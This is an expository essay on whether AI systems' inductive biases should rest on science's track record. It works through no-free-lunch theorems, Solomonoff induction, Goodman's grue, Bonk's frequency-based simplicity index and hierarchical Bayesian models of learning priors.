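# Should the inductive biases of AI be calibrated to the track record of human science?

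## Inductive bias, priors and what "simple" means

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data equally well. Every learner has one, whether a scientist drawing a line through measurements, a statistical program or a neural network, because any finite set of observations fits many rules that disagree about unobserved cases. The theories and equations that scientists have proposed, together with how well each has done, form a long record of such preferences. Designers of AI systems, which now do a growing share of scientific work, can base a system's preferences on that record, on some general measure of simplicity, or on the system's own experience of the world. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about which source is best.

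### Two rules that fit the same data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round after 18, as a clock's does after 12. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would predict that 0 goes to 0, because the rule f₁(x) = x comes to mind at once. But the rule f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the observations just as well. The product it adds is zero at the three observed inputs and nowhere else.

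| Input | 4 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| f₂ | 4 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A fourth observation would eliminate at least one of the two, but we could then use a longer product to construct a new rival. 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner's preference for f₁ must therefore come from something other than these data.

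Bayesian statistics expresses the bias as a prior, which is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before taking the data at hand into account. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Since f₁ and f₂ both gave the three observations probability 1, the multiplication doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities, and a learner that began by thinking f₁ a thousand times more likely than f₂ still thinks so afterwards. A learner that began with equal probability on every possible rule has learned nothing about 0 and still gives each of the 19 answers probability 1/19.

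Priors that look modest can have drastic effects. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider the share of ravens that are black and spread the prior evenly over every value from 0 to 1. This gives sensible forecasts for the next bird. After n black ravens and no others, it is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). But an even spread gives zero probability to the share being exactly 1, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so even after a million black ravens the learner is certain that not all ravens are black. A learner that moves half of the prior onto exactly 1 is about 99 per cent confident that all ravens are black after seeing a hundred black ones. The two learners differ only in whether their priors give exact universal laws any probability.

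### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that turn this point into a general limit on learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings, from the earlier mornings alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong on all three days in one. If the eight histories are weighted equally, every method therefore has an expected error of one half, whether it consists of predicting that the past will continue or that it will reverse.

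The theorem proper concerns a learner that receives some cases with one of two labels attached and must label the others. It states that every such learner has an expected error of one half, on these assumptions:

- every possible way of labelling the cases has the same weight;
- only cases outside the training examples count towards the error;
- a prediction is simply right or wrong, with no credit for near misses;
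- the learner works from the data alone, as a fixed function from examples to predictions.

Critics have mostly attacked the equal weighting. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that learning is by definition impossible in a world where every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, so all learners unsurprisingly do equally badly there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorem is a reason to assume an even distribution and treats it as a mathematical tool. For Wolpert, it shows that a learner does well to the extent that it matches the actual distribution of problems. Knowing that the real world is not uniform does not tell us which learner matches it.

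Wolpert's example is cross-validation, which means setting some data aside and choosing the method that predicts them best. Averaged over all problems, choosing the method that predicts them *worst* does equally well. No working scientist would do that, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an implicit prior in favour of testing on fresh data, one that nobody debates and that is very hard to express mathematically.

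A weaker statement holds without the equal weighting, and it is enough for most purposes. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods do not really work from data alone. The user also supplies a family of hypotheses to choose from, which makes the bias explicit, and the theory then guarantees good performance relative to that family.

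A learner might try to get the missing bias from experience, by preferring whatever kind of hypothesis has worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to this approach. If a learner has seen the complete correct rule for each of a thousand past problems, every candidate rule for problem 1,001 is consistent with that history in equally many ways. The history therefore favours none of them unless the learner already assumes that new problems resemble old ones in some particular respect. Anyone who predicts anything makes some assumption of this kind, so the history of science can still be useful, but it yields a prior only in combination with a view about which resemblances matter.

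### Three measures of simplicity

Simplicity is the usual candidate for a bias that everyone could share. Occam's razor is the maxim that a learner should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Applying it requires a simplicity measure, a rule that ranks hypotheses from simple to complex.

Counting adjustable parameters is the most familiar such rule. A straight line a₁x + a₀ has two and a general cubic has four, which in the example's arithmetic gives 361 lines and 130,321 cubics. Some cubic will pass through any three points, so finding one that does is weak evidence for it. On this count f₁, a line, beats f₂, which multiplies out to the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. But f₂ also belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has two adjustable parameters and 361 members, the same as the lines. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they rigged this family after seeing the data, which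 is a fair objection. They answer that readers can recognize the rigging from their prior sense of which families are natural, but not from the parameter count. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) makes the same point with the line y = Ax + b and the fixed-width parabola y = x² + Ax + b, which both have two parameters and are each the better model for some data. Preferring low powers of x does not help much either, since that rule fails badly on a staircase that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, even though the staircase is a simple idea.

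Description length measures complexity in bits instead of parameters, counting the bits needed to state a hypothesis and then the data with its help. When several hypotheses fit the data perfectly, the minimum-description-length rule selects the one with the shortest statement. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so at most 1,024 can be described in ten bits or fewer. Preferring short descriptions works because a small set of hypotheses is unlikely to contain one that fits many observations by luck. If the true rule has a k-bit description, a number of examples proportional to k is enough to bring the error on similar cases below any chosen level.

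That guarantee has a condition, and whether the condition holds depends on the language. Suppose a language uses one bit to say whether a rule is a line or a general cubic, then about 8.5 bits to specify which line or about 17 to specify which cubic. Stating the line f₁ takes 9.5 bits and stating the cubic f₂ takes 18. A second language that replaces the family of lines with the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ reverses the two lengths. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias, and reports no known theorem that connects an individual model's complexity, measured in this way, to how well it generalizes.

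A code length of L bits also corresponds exactly to a probability of 2 to the minus L, so either can be converted into the other. Any prior, however strange, therefore becomes a simplicity measure once someone assigns short codes to whatever the prior makes probable. This leads Ebtekar and colleagues to remark that "simplicity" looks like a catch-all word for any preference a learner might have.

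In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious measure, which is meant to avoid this problem by admitting every possible program as a hypothesis. It uses a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of data is the sum of the weights of all the inputs that make the computer print something beginning with that string, excluding any input that just adds bits to a shorter one that already does so. Roughly, it is the chance of producing the data by feeding the machine coin flips. On a standard score that penalizes confident mistakes, the total loss of a learner with this prior never exceeds a rival's by more than the length in bits of the rival's program, however long the data run on. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly.

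*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that what counts as simple still depends on the choice of language. Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two short lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes about six, so Solomonoff's prior seems to favour another zero, as most people would expect. But a universal computer could have "ten zeros, then ones" among its basic operations, and on that machine the switch to ones would be the simpler hypothesis. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue".

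### How far two languages can disagree

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach can reply with a theorem. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that, for every string of data, the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most c bits. The proof uses an interpreter, written in one language, that runs programs written in the other. Attaching the interpreter to the front of any program in the second language lets it run in the first, and adds only the interpreter's length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example and notes that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states the result in terms of probability. The prior on one machine is always at least 2^(−L) times the prior on another, where L is the interpreter's length in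 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds that, when data follow a fixed computable pattern, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

This is reassuring if a learner has gigabytes of data, but nearly useless if it has three data points. The three observations in the example together carry about 13 bits, while an interpreter of only 125 characters is 1,000 bits long. A bound of 1,000 bits allows the probabilities that two languages give a hypothesis to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both languages can satisfy the theorem even if one makes it almost certain that 0 goes to 0 and the other makes it almost certain that 0 goes to 9.

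It also matters whether the machines are chosen before or after the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the complexity per symbol measured by two fixed machines converges as the data grow, but that if the machines are picked after the data, the gap between them can be any size. Muhlstein proves a version of this: any finite set of hypotheses that fit some finite data can be ranked in any order by choosing a suitable language. Neth argues that even the long-run agreement holds only for the ideal, incomputable priors. Any computable approximation that is a proper probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations that exclude different sequences are not guaranteed ever to agree.

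Leike observes that defining a natural machine as one that a standard machine can simulate with a short interpreter only moves the choice to the standard machine. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the choice of machine. They give the universal computer access to all the information its owner already has, so that "simple" means easy to reach from that information. Young reaches a similar conclusion with a proof that an ideal learner that updates on earlier data sets is equivalent to one that switches to a better reference machine. If the proof is right, past experience can be used to choose the reference machine, and the achievements of science are an obvious body of experience to use. They would matter most where data are scarce, because any reasonable reference machine will do when data are abundant.

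### Where an AI's bias comes from

In an actual AI system the bias has three possible homes, and a proposal to change it has to say which one it means.

Researchers choose a deep neural network's architecture and training procedure before training it on any data. Muhlstein lists the ingredients: the layout of the network, the starting values of its weights, the algorithm that adjusts them, the rule for when to stop, any penalty on large weights, and the definition of an error. Nobody assigns a probability to f₁ or f₂, but together these choices make some functions far easier to reach than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) takes its title from this effect.

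Training data are also a source of bias, because bias is relative to the particular data a model is asked to interpret. When someone shows a language model three pairs of numbers, everything it learned from its training text acts as a prior. Two networks of identical design, one trained on physics papers and the other on random programs, could well continue the same short series differently.

An explicit prior is a set of probabilities that the designer states outright or has a program calculate. Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes, used roughly this kind of prior. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that Adam represented background biology and competing hypotheses in logic, ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revised their probabilities based on the results. People can read and edit an explicit prior, whereas they mostly have to infer a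 large neural network's bias from its behavior.

### Two meanings of "calibrated to the record"

Calibrating an AI's biases to the record of science may mean matching its prior probabilities to the frequency of past success. Suppose a catalogue holds 200 proposed laws in which one quantity is proportional to another and 200 in which it is a cubic function of the other, and that 50 of the proportional laws and 2 of the cubic ones survived testing. A prior matched to these frequencies would make a new proportional law 25 times as probable as a new cubic one. Weather forecasts are calibrated in the same sense when rain falls on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. This kind of calibration requires a record of failures as well as successes. Someone must also decide which proposals count as the same kind, and that decision again depends on language, because f₂ belongs both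 to the cubics and to many narrower families.

The phrase may instead mean that the system should absorb scientists' preferences by training on their writing. It would learn which theories scientists explain at length in their papers and textbooks, which they call elegant and which they never mention. This can give a different result from counting successes. If physicists admire symmetrical equations more than the survival rate of such equations warrants, a system trained on their prose would copy the excess, whereas a frequency-based prior would correct it. But the prose also contains reasons and doubts that a catalogue of equations would not preserve. Evidence that one kind of calibration works is therefore not yet evidence that the other does.

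There are four views on how an AI should choose between hypotheses when the data do not settle the matter. On the first, it should have a record-based prior, which favours hypotheses resembling those that have succeeded in science, because what people call simplicity is ultimately a summary of that success. On the second, it should rank hypotheses by a general measure of simplicity, such as program length, regardless of which theories have succeeded. On the third, which is more empiricist, designers should build in as little as possible and let the system form its preferences from its own experience of the world. On the fourth, an AI should share human priors for safety, even if this makes it somewhat worse at discovery, because people could then better predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong.

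## The view that simplicity is a summary of past success

The case for a record-based prior begins with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the colour "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Extending "green" to emeralds first examined after that date predicts that they will be green, while extending "grue" predicts that they will be blue. We cannot choose between these predictions from the observations alone, just as we could not choose between f₁ and f₂ from three data points.

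"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on the language a person starts with. The word "bleen" reverses "grue" and means blue for anything examined before the date and green for everything else. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", so "green" would look contrived to them.

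Goodman's own answer, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was to look at what people have done with the two words. They have projected "green" countless times, which means extending it from cases they had examined to cases they had not, and they have almost never projected "grue". Goodman called "green" the better entrenched predicate and held that when two projections conflict, the better entrenched one should win. (More general beliefs, which Goodman called overhypotheses, can also lend a projection support.)

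Actual use matters because success alone can't distinguish the two words, since every past prediction that came true in terms of green would also have come true in terms of grue. People made their predictions in terms of green, so any prior drawn from the record of science inherits the vocabulary of the scientists who made that record. Goodman wanted to codify the inductions that people accept, and left aside why those inductions work. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, doubts that entrenchment achieves even this, arguing that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no easier to access than facts about which classes matter in nature. If people had meant grue by "green", they would still have called every emerald so far "green".

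### From words to equations

Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, applies the idea of entrenchment to families of equations. He criticizes the usual practice of measuring an equation's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters. People judge sin x to be simpler than sin x + cos x before they count anything. Biologists studying salmon growth compare two curves, L(1 − e^(−k(t − t₀))) and L·exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀))), which have the same parameters but don't strike anyone as equally simple. The count also depends on how the formula is written. The formula ab/r² has two parameters, or one if a and b are merged into a single number, which makes little sense when they are the masses of two different bodies.

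Karl Popper favored the parameter count because equations with fewer parameters are easier to refute. Another argument for it uses a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which implies that, among models that fit the data equally well, those with fewer parameters should predict new data better. Bonk replies that both arguments are about parameters, and that they bear on simplicity only for someone who already believes that simplicity is the number of parameters.

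Bonk also rejects the idea that a simple equation is one that is easy to work with. Software now does that work, and a biologist has no reason to think that salmon grow according to the formula the world's best mathematician finds easiest.

The functions in the standard examples of simple laws are all common ones. Straight lines turn up in every quantitative science, and electrical engineers use sines because sines have so often worked for oscillations. Formulas with high powers and many brackets have rarely succeeded, and those that did have seldom carried over to another subject. Bonk concludes that judgements of simplicity track how often a family of functions has succeeded. It follows that any function could have become simple if it had succeeded often enough, and that judgements of simplicity should differ between disciplines and change over time. Astronomers may have kept to circles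 for so long less because of Platonic ideas of perfection than because circles had described the planets so well.

### Bonk's index of simplicity

To make this precise, Bonk starts with a space of functions and a basis for it. A basis is a set of functions such that every function in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. For polynomials, the basis can be 1, x, x², x³ and so on. Each function f then has an index of simplicity c(f), which meets four conditions.

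1. *Range.* The index lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is the simplest.
2. *Coefficients.* Functions that use the same blocks in different amounts have the same index. Thus x² + 3x³ is exactly as simple as 25x² − 103x³.
3. *Products.* The index of a sum is no greater than the product of the indices of its blocks.
4. *Total.* If one function represents each possible combination of blocks, the indices of these representatives add up to 1.

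Bonk includes the total condition in order to read the index as a frequency. Taking −log c turns the index into a measure of complexity that runs from 0 upwards. The product condition then ensures that the complexity of a sum is at least the combined complexity of its parts.

Suppose a small science uses only the blocks x, x² and x³, and its journals contain 1,200 successful fits. In the invented numbers below, each sum's index equals the product of its parts' indices, which is the highest value the product condition allows.

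| Form of law | Successful fits | Index c | Complexity (−log₂ c, in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 720 | 0.600 | 0.74 |
| ax² | 240 | 0.200 | 2.32 |
| ax + bx² | 144 | 0.120 | 3.06 |
| ax³ | 50 | 0.042 | 4.58 |
| ax + bx³ | 30 | 0.025 | 5.32 |
| ax² + bx³ | 10 | 0.008 | 6.91 |
| ax + bx² + cx³ | 6 | 0.005 | 7.64 |

Counting parameters would make ax³ simpler than ax + bx², since it has one parameter instead of two. In this science the order is reversed, because the two-parameter form has succeeded almost three times as often. If the logarithms are to base 2, the last column is also a description length, in a language that assigns shorter codes to forms that have succeeded more often.

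### How a frequency becomes a prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities, and measured complexity by adding up variables, exponents and parameters. Sober, in *Parsimony*, asks why anyone should believe such a prior. Favouring a straight line over a parabola means betting that the coefficient of x² is exactly zero. It would be similarly odd to bet that a pin dropped on a mile-long line will land exactly at the start, knowing nothing about how it is dropped.

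Bonk can answer that we do know something about how the pin falls. In the invented science, the coefficient of x² has been exactly zero in 800 of the 1,200 known laws. Bonk turns that frequency into a degree of belief using the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no more relevant information, should believe in the event to that degree. Bonk substitutes the relative frequency of past success for the chance, so a form's prior probability equals its index. If new data rule out every form except ax + bx² and ax³, and both fit perfectly, their probabilities are in the ratio 144 to 50, or about 74 per cent to 26.

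This also avoids Popper's objection that "it is a line" cannot be more probable than "it is a parabola", since a straight line is a parabola whose x² coefficient is zero. Bonk's classes don't overlap, because a form counts as using a block only if that block's coefficient is not zero.

The argument is weakest where it substitutes a frequency for a chance. That is legitimate if the new problem resembles a random draw from the old ones, which is an assumption about the world. The choice of frequency also matters. The total condition commits Bonk to using each form's share of all successes rather than its success rate. Suppose scientists tried ax on 2,000 problems to get their 720 successes, and ax² on only 250 to get their 240. The success rates are 36 and 96 per cent, so ranking by rate would put ax² first, even though ax has more successes. Shares are the right quantity for guessing which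 form the next law will take, as long as scientists looked equally hard for every form. If they tried straight lines eight times as often because straight lines came to mind first, the prior partly reflects that habit.

### Why sine is both simple and infinitely complex

In a basis of sines and cosines, sin x is a single block with a long history of success. In the polynomial basis, it is the infinite sum x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. The product of infinitely many small indices is zero, so its complexity is infinite. Bonk accepts that a sine is complicated when written as a power series. Its evident simplicity in describing oscillations shows that polynomials are the wrong basis for them. Scientists choose a basis using the data, what has worked for similar data, and what they believe about the causes. For example, someone who thinks they are watching radioactive decay will start with exponentials.

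That makes the basis part of the record too, but not the scales of measurement. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, generates almost noiseless data from the straight line y = x, then replaces x with z = arcsin x, which turns the true curve into y = sin z. Polynomials up to the fourth degree fit the rescaled data well within their range but fail just beyond it. Bonk avoids the difficulty by assuming that the quantities and their scales are settled before anyone generalizes. In practice, scientists rescale quantities all the time. Norton mentions decibels and the magnitudes of stars, which are both logarithmic. He thinks a good descriptive language is one in which the truths about a subject are simple. If so, straight lines have an excellent record partly because people chose scales on which the laws were straight.

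### Taste that follows success

In *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, McAllister (1989) explains scientists' sense of beauty by the same mechanism. He separates two kinds of standard. Consistency, accuracy, scope and fruitfulness define closeness to the truth, and they stay fixed. Simplicity, symmetry, the availability of a picture or mechanical model, and agreement with current metaphysics are aesthetic standards, and their content changes over time. John Dalton's faith in the simplest numerical ratios led to the formula HO for water. Ernst Mach's idea of economy excluded atoms. In 1914 Einstein and Max Planck disagreed about whether the simplest physics takes accelerated or unaccelerated motion as basic.

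McAllister's explanation is now known as the aesthetic induction. A scientific community weights each aesthetic feature in proportion to the empirical success so far of all the theories that seemed to have it. The more a theory resembles past successful theories, the more beautiful it looks. Taste therefore lags behind evidence, which is harmless while new theories resemble old ones. A revolution happens when scientists find the most successful theory ugly by their current standards and can no longer ignore the conflict. Some then keep their old taste while others follow the evidence, and the successful theory's features eventually become the new standard of beauty.

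On this account, Kepler was a revolutionary and Copernicus was not. Copernicus's sun-centred system of circles met the aesthetic standards of the old astronomy, while both Aristotelians and strict Copernicans found Kepler's ellipses ugly. Quantum theory also broke with established taste. Planck admitted that its predictions were good but would not accept its discontinuity and indeterminism as permanent, and Einstein resisted its abandonment of causality from 1927 on.

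Bonk and McAllister describe much the same process but draw opposite conclusions. Bonk holds that simplicity counts as evidence because it tracks success. McAllister denies that there is any lawlike connection between beauty and truth, and regards the conservatives in a revolution as irrational. The disagreement narrows if the preference for simplicity is a probability that evidence can overturn. The conservatives' error was then to let a summary of old successes outweigh the new ones. In the invented science, the least favoured form starts at a probability of 0.005 and becomes the most probable hypothesis once the data favour it by more than 199 to 1 over everything else. A form that started at zero could not recover in this way.

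### Forms with no record

Most functions have never served as a law, so their frequency of success is zero. Bonk at first defends the zero as realistic, because scientists discard the whole model space and choose another when the data require a form that hasn't been tested. But a learner that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, as with the learner that could never believe all ravens are black. Bonk therefore recommends replacing every zero with an arbitrary small placeholder.

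A basis usually has infinitely many blocks, and infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to 1, so the placeholders must shrink along some ordering of the untried forms. A record of success cannot supply that ordering, because these forms have no record. The record-based prior therefore still needs a general simplicity measure for untried forms, and description length is an obvious candidate.

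The view handles new combinations of familiar blocks better. Even if nobody had ever fitted ax + bx² + cx³, we could still estimate its index at about 0.005 by multiplying the indices of its parts. But the product condition need not hold in real sciences. The distance covered by a car that accelerates steadily from a running start is vt + ½at², a sum of two blocks, and in a science of motion the sum might well succeed more often than either part alone. If the sum accounted for half of all successes, ax for 40 per cent and ax² for 10 per cent, the sum's frequency would be 0.5, but the product condition would cap its index at 0.04. Bonk would then have to give up either the condition or the claim that the index tracks success.

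A record of past success also depends on what counts as a success. Bonk mentions good predictions, useful definitions and absorption into wider theories. He grants that "frequency of successful use" is vague, but thinks that rough comparisons between the forms under consideration are enough and that scientists learn to make them in training. Training would not remove two distortions, though. Nearly every smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, as Bonk observes, so some of the successes of straight lines only show that people measured over a narrow range. And Norton's fourth-degree polynomial would have counted as a success until someone measured outside the original range.

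### Using induction to defend induction

Under Bonk's argument, the claim that the simplest family consistent with the data is most likely to be true becomes the claim that the family that has succeeded most often is most likely to be true. This is enumerative induction, which infers that what has usually been so will be so again. Bonk calls it the most simplistic kind of induction and accepts that it may be wrong more often than right. The natural defence, that it has frequently led to true conclusions, is itself an enumerative induction.

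Bonk's reply comes from the philosophers David Papineau and D. H. Mellor. The argument uses the rule it defends but does not include its conclusion among its premises. This is called rule circularity, and it may be acceptable on an externalist theory of justification, which holds that a belief is justified if the method that produced it is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer can prove that it is. So if induction is reliable, someone who concludes by induction that it is reliable has a justified belief. Bonk only sketches this reply and relies more on the claim that anyone who accepts induction has no separate reason to be sceptical about simplicity.

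The reply doesn't much help someone who has yet to choose a method. A person who always expects past patterns to reverse can defend the habit in the same way: it has nearly always failed, so it is due to succeed. An externalist will say that only one of the two methods is reliable, which may be true, but we can't tell from the argument which one it is. The conditional is more persuasive, but accepting induction in general doesn't settle which cases to count. The salmon biologist could consult the record of growth curves in fish, of growth curves in general, or of all equations in science, and each would be a good induction from past success.

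### One record or many

Sober and Norton think that the choice depends on facts about the subject, and that simplicity has no force apart from those facts. Norton gives the example of bird tracks on a beach. A single line of alternating left and right prints suggests one bird, which is also a simpler explanation than two one-legged birds hopping in step. Where tracks criss-cross the sand in all directions, one very busy bird would still be the simplest explanation, but nobody believes it. People rely on what they know about birds in both cases, and in the first case "simplest" is just a short way of referring to that knowledge. Norton similarly argues that the inference that emeralds are green works because someone chose its terms with the relevant facts already in mind.

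Sober's example is Francis Crick's argument that all living things have a common ancestor because they share nearly the same genetic code. One origin is more parsimonious than 27, but the argument's strength comes from biology. The code is arbitrary and changing it is usually harmful, so we would expect a shared code if life had one origin, while it would be a remarkable coincidence if life had 27. Velasco, in a review of Sober's work on the subject, writes that Sober went on to suggest that there may be no reason to keep using Ockham's razor at all.

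This does support keeping separate records for different fields. Nineteenth-century astronomers who found a new comet tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola, and never a straight line. Most comets have very elongated orbits and are visible only near the sun, where the three curves are hard to tell apart. The American agency that predicts tides uses a standard set of 37 waves, most with periods derived from the motions of the moon and sun. The formula has a great many parameters, but it works. Pooling the records of unlike fields can also lose information. If nine in ten laws are sines in one field and straight lines in another of the same size, the merged record gives each form half, which doesn't help anyone choose between them in either field.

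But Norton's cases count against relying on tallies alone, even local ones. Astronomers got their parabola from the theory of gravitation together with a fact about comets. Einstein's theory explained the slow turning of Mercury's orbit in 1915, and as soon as astronomers accepted it, their default curve for a planet became a slowly rotating ellipse. A tally of successful curves would have needed data from many more planets to support the same change, which is McAllister's lag again. These cases suggest that an AI that inherits only the shapes of past equations lacks the part of the record that scientists used to judge when to expect each shape.

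Local facts also don't escape the circularity problem as easily as Norton hopes. As Skeels explains in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, the idea is that the regress of justification stops at facts because facts, unlike beliefs, need no justification. But a scientist can only use a fact by believing it, and usually believes it on inductive grounds. For example, Newton assigned sunlight and the light of a kitchen fire to the same cause. Norton thinks Newton tacitly assumed that hardly anything except burning produces intense light. That assumption fitted everything then known, but it was false, since the sun shines by nuclear fusion. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects instead that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, and that no local fact can settle these disputes.

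Keeping a separate record for each field also leaves less data in each. Bonk expects judgements of simplicity to carry little authority in a young science, where there is not much success to track. Five known laws are too few to give a usable frequency for a sixth, so an estimate for such a field has to draw on the records of neighbouring fields. How much weight those records should get depends on how similar the fields are, which the laws already found in them can help to show.

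## How a hierarchical Bayesian model learns its prior from earlier problems

A hierarchical Bayesian model specifies precisely how to use evidence from neighbouring fields when a field has few known laws. The prior over specific hypotheses depends on more general hypotheses, and the learner updates both kinds of hypotheses from the same data. Statisticians have long used such models, psychologists use them to explain how children learn words, and some philosophers think they also describe how scientists choose between theories.

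### Marbles from a stack of bags

Goodman illustrated the idea with a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that each holds marbles of only one colour, black in some bags and white in others. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest are probably black too. A single marble would normally be poor evidence for this. The conclusion depends on an overhypothesis, the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use the word for any abstract knowledge that sets up a range of more specific hypotheses, and show how a learner can acquire it from data.

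The lowest level of their model holds the share of black marbles in each bag. The next level describes the stack and includes a number A, which is small if the marbles within a bag tend to match. The top level is a prior over A. If the two colours are equally common in the stack as a whole, the prior for each bag is a symmetric Beta distribution of total weight A, which works as though the learner had already drawn A/2 black and A/2 white marbles from the bag. After one real black marble, the chance that the next is black is (1 + A/2)/(1 + A), which is 0.95 if A is 0.1 and 0.55 if A is 10.

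The learner can infer which value to use from earlier bags. Suppose it considers only these two values, starts with equal probability on each, and draws two marbles from each earlier bag. The same formula gives the chance that a pair matches as 0.95 for A = 0.1 and 0.55 for the other value. Each matching pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A = 0.1 by 1.75, and each mixed pair divides them by ten.

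| Pairs from earlier bags | Odds of A = 0.1 against A = 10 | Chance of a second black marble from a new bag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 matching | 5.4 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 matching | 269 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 9 matching, 1 mixed | 15 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 matching, 5 mixed | 1 to 6,093 | 0.55 |

The full model of Kemp and colleagues allows any positive A and learns the average mix of colours. After 20 bags, 10 all black and 10 all white, it estimates from one black marble that 99 per cent of a new bag is black. With A fixed at 1, the estimate is 75 per cent, whatever the earlier bags contained. People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unknown tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that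 members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight.

Kemp and colleagues also asked how best to spread 64 draws over a set of uniform bags. Drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the most information about uniformity. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gave none, because the first marble from a bag is equally likely to be black whatever A is. The model's conclusions about the stack could even be more certain than its conclusions about any single bag in it. If we think of fields of science as bags and their laws as marbles, we would learn more about how uniform fields are from a few laws in each of many fields than from many laws in only two.

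### From marbles to theories

Henderson, Noah Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, apply the same approach to science. They start from the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists work within paradigms, which determine which specific theories they consider. For example, naturalists placed all living things in a single line, the great chain of being, until Linnaeus found that a branching tree organized the data better. The line and the tree were rival general theories, and evidence could bear on them only through the particular classifications each allowed.

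Their main worked example is curve fitting, with three levels of theory above the data.

1. The top level, T₂, says whether curves are sums of powers of x or sums of sines.
2. The middle level, T₁, sets the number of terms, so that among the polynomials one model generates straight lines, another quadratics, and so on.
3. The bottom level, T₀, is a specific curve such as 2x + 1, which gives a probability to any set of noisy measurements.

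Each level has a prior that is conditional on the level above. For example, the curve 2x + 1 has one probability given the linear model and a different one given the quadratic model. The quadratic model can also generate this curve, as 0x² + 2x + 1, but it spreads its probability over many more curves.

When data D arrive, Bayes' rule applies first to the curves within each model:

p(T₀ | D, T₁) = p(D | T₀) × p(T₀ | T₁) / p(D | T₁)

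The denominator is the average probability of the data under the model's curves, weighted by each curve's prior. This average is the model's score at the next level up. Multiplying it by the model's prior, p(T₁ | T₂), and rescaling gives the model's posterior. Averaging the models' scores gives a score for powers or for sines, and the same step could be repeated for any number of levels.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on noisy points from the cubic 100(x − 3)(x − 12)(x − 17), with equal priors on the number of terms and on the two kinds of curve, polynomials and sines. With only a few points, the straight line was the most probable polynomial model, and higher-order polynomials overtook it as points accumulated. At the top level, which compares the two kinds of curve, sines were more probable at first, but polynomials, the correct kind, gradually overtook them. Bonk left this choice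 of basis to scientists' judgement, whereas the hierarchical model infers it from the data, although it favoured the wrong basis when the sample was small.

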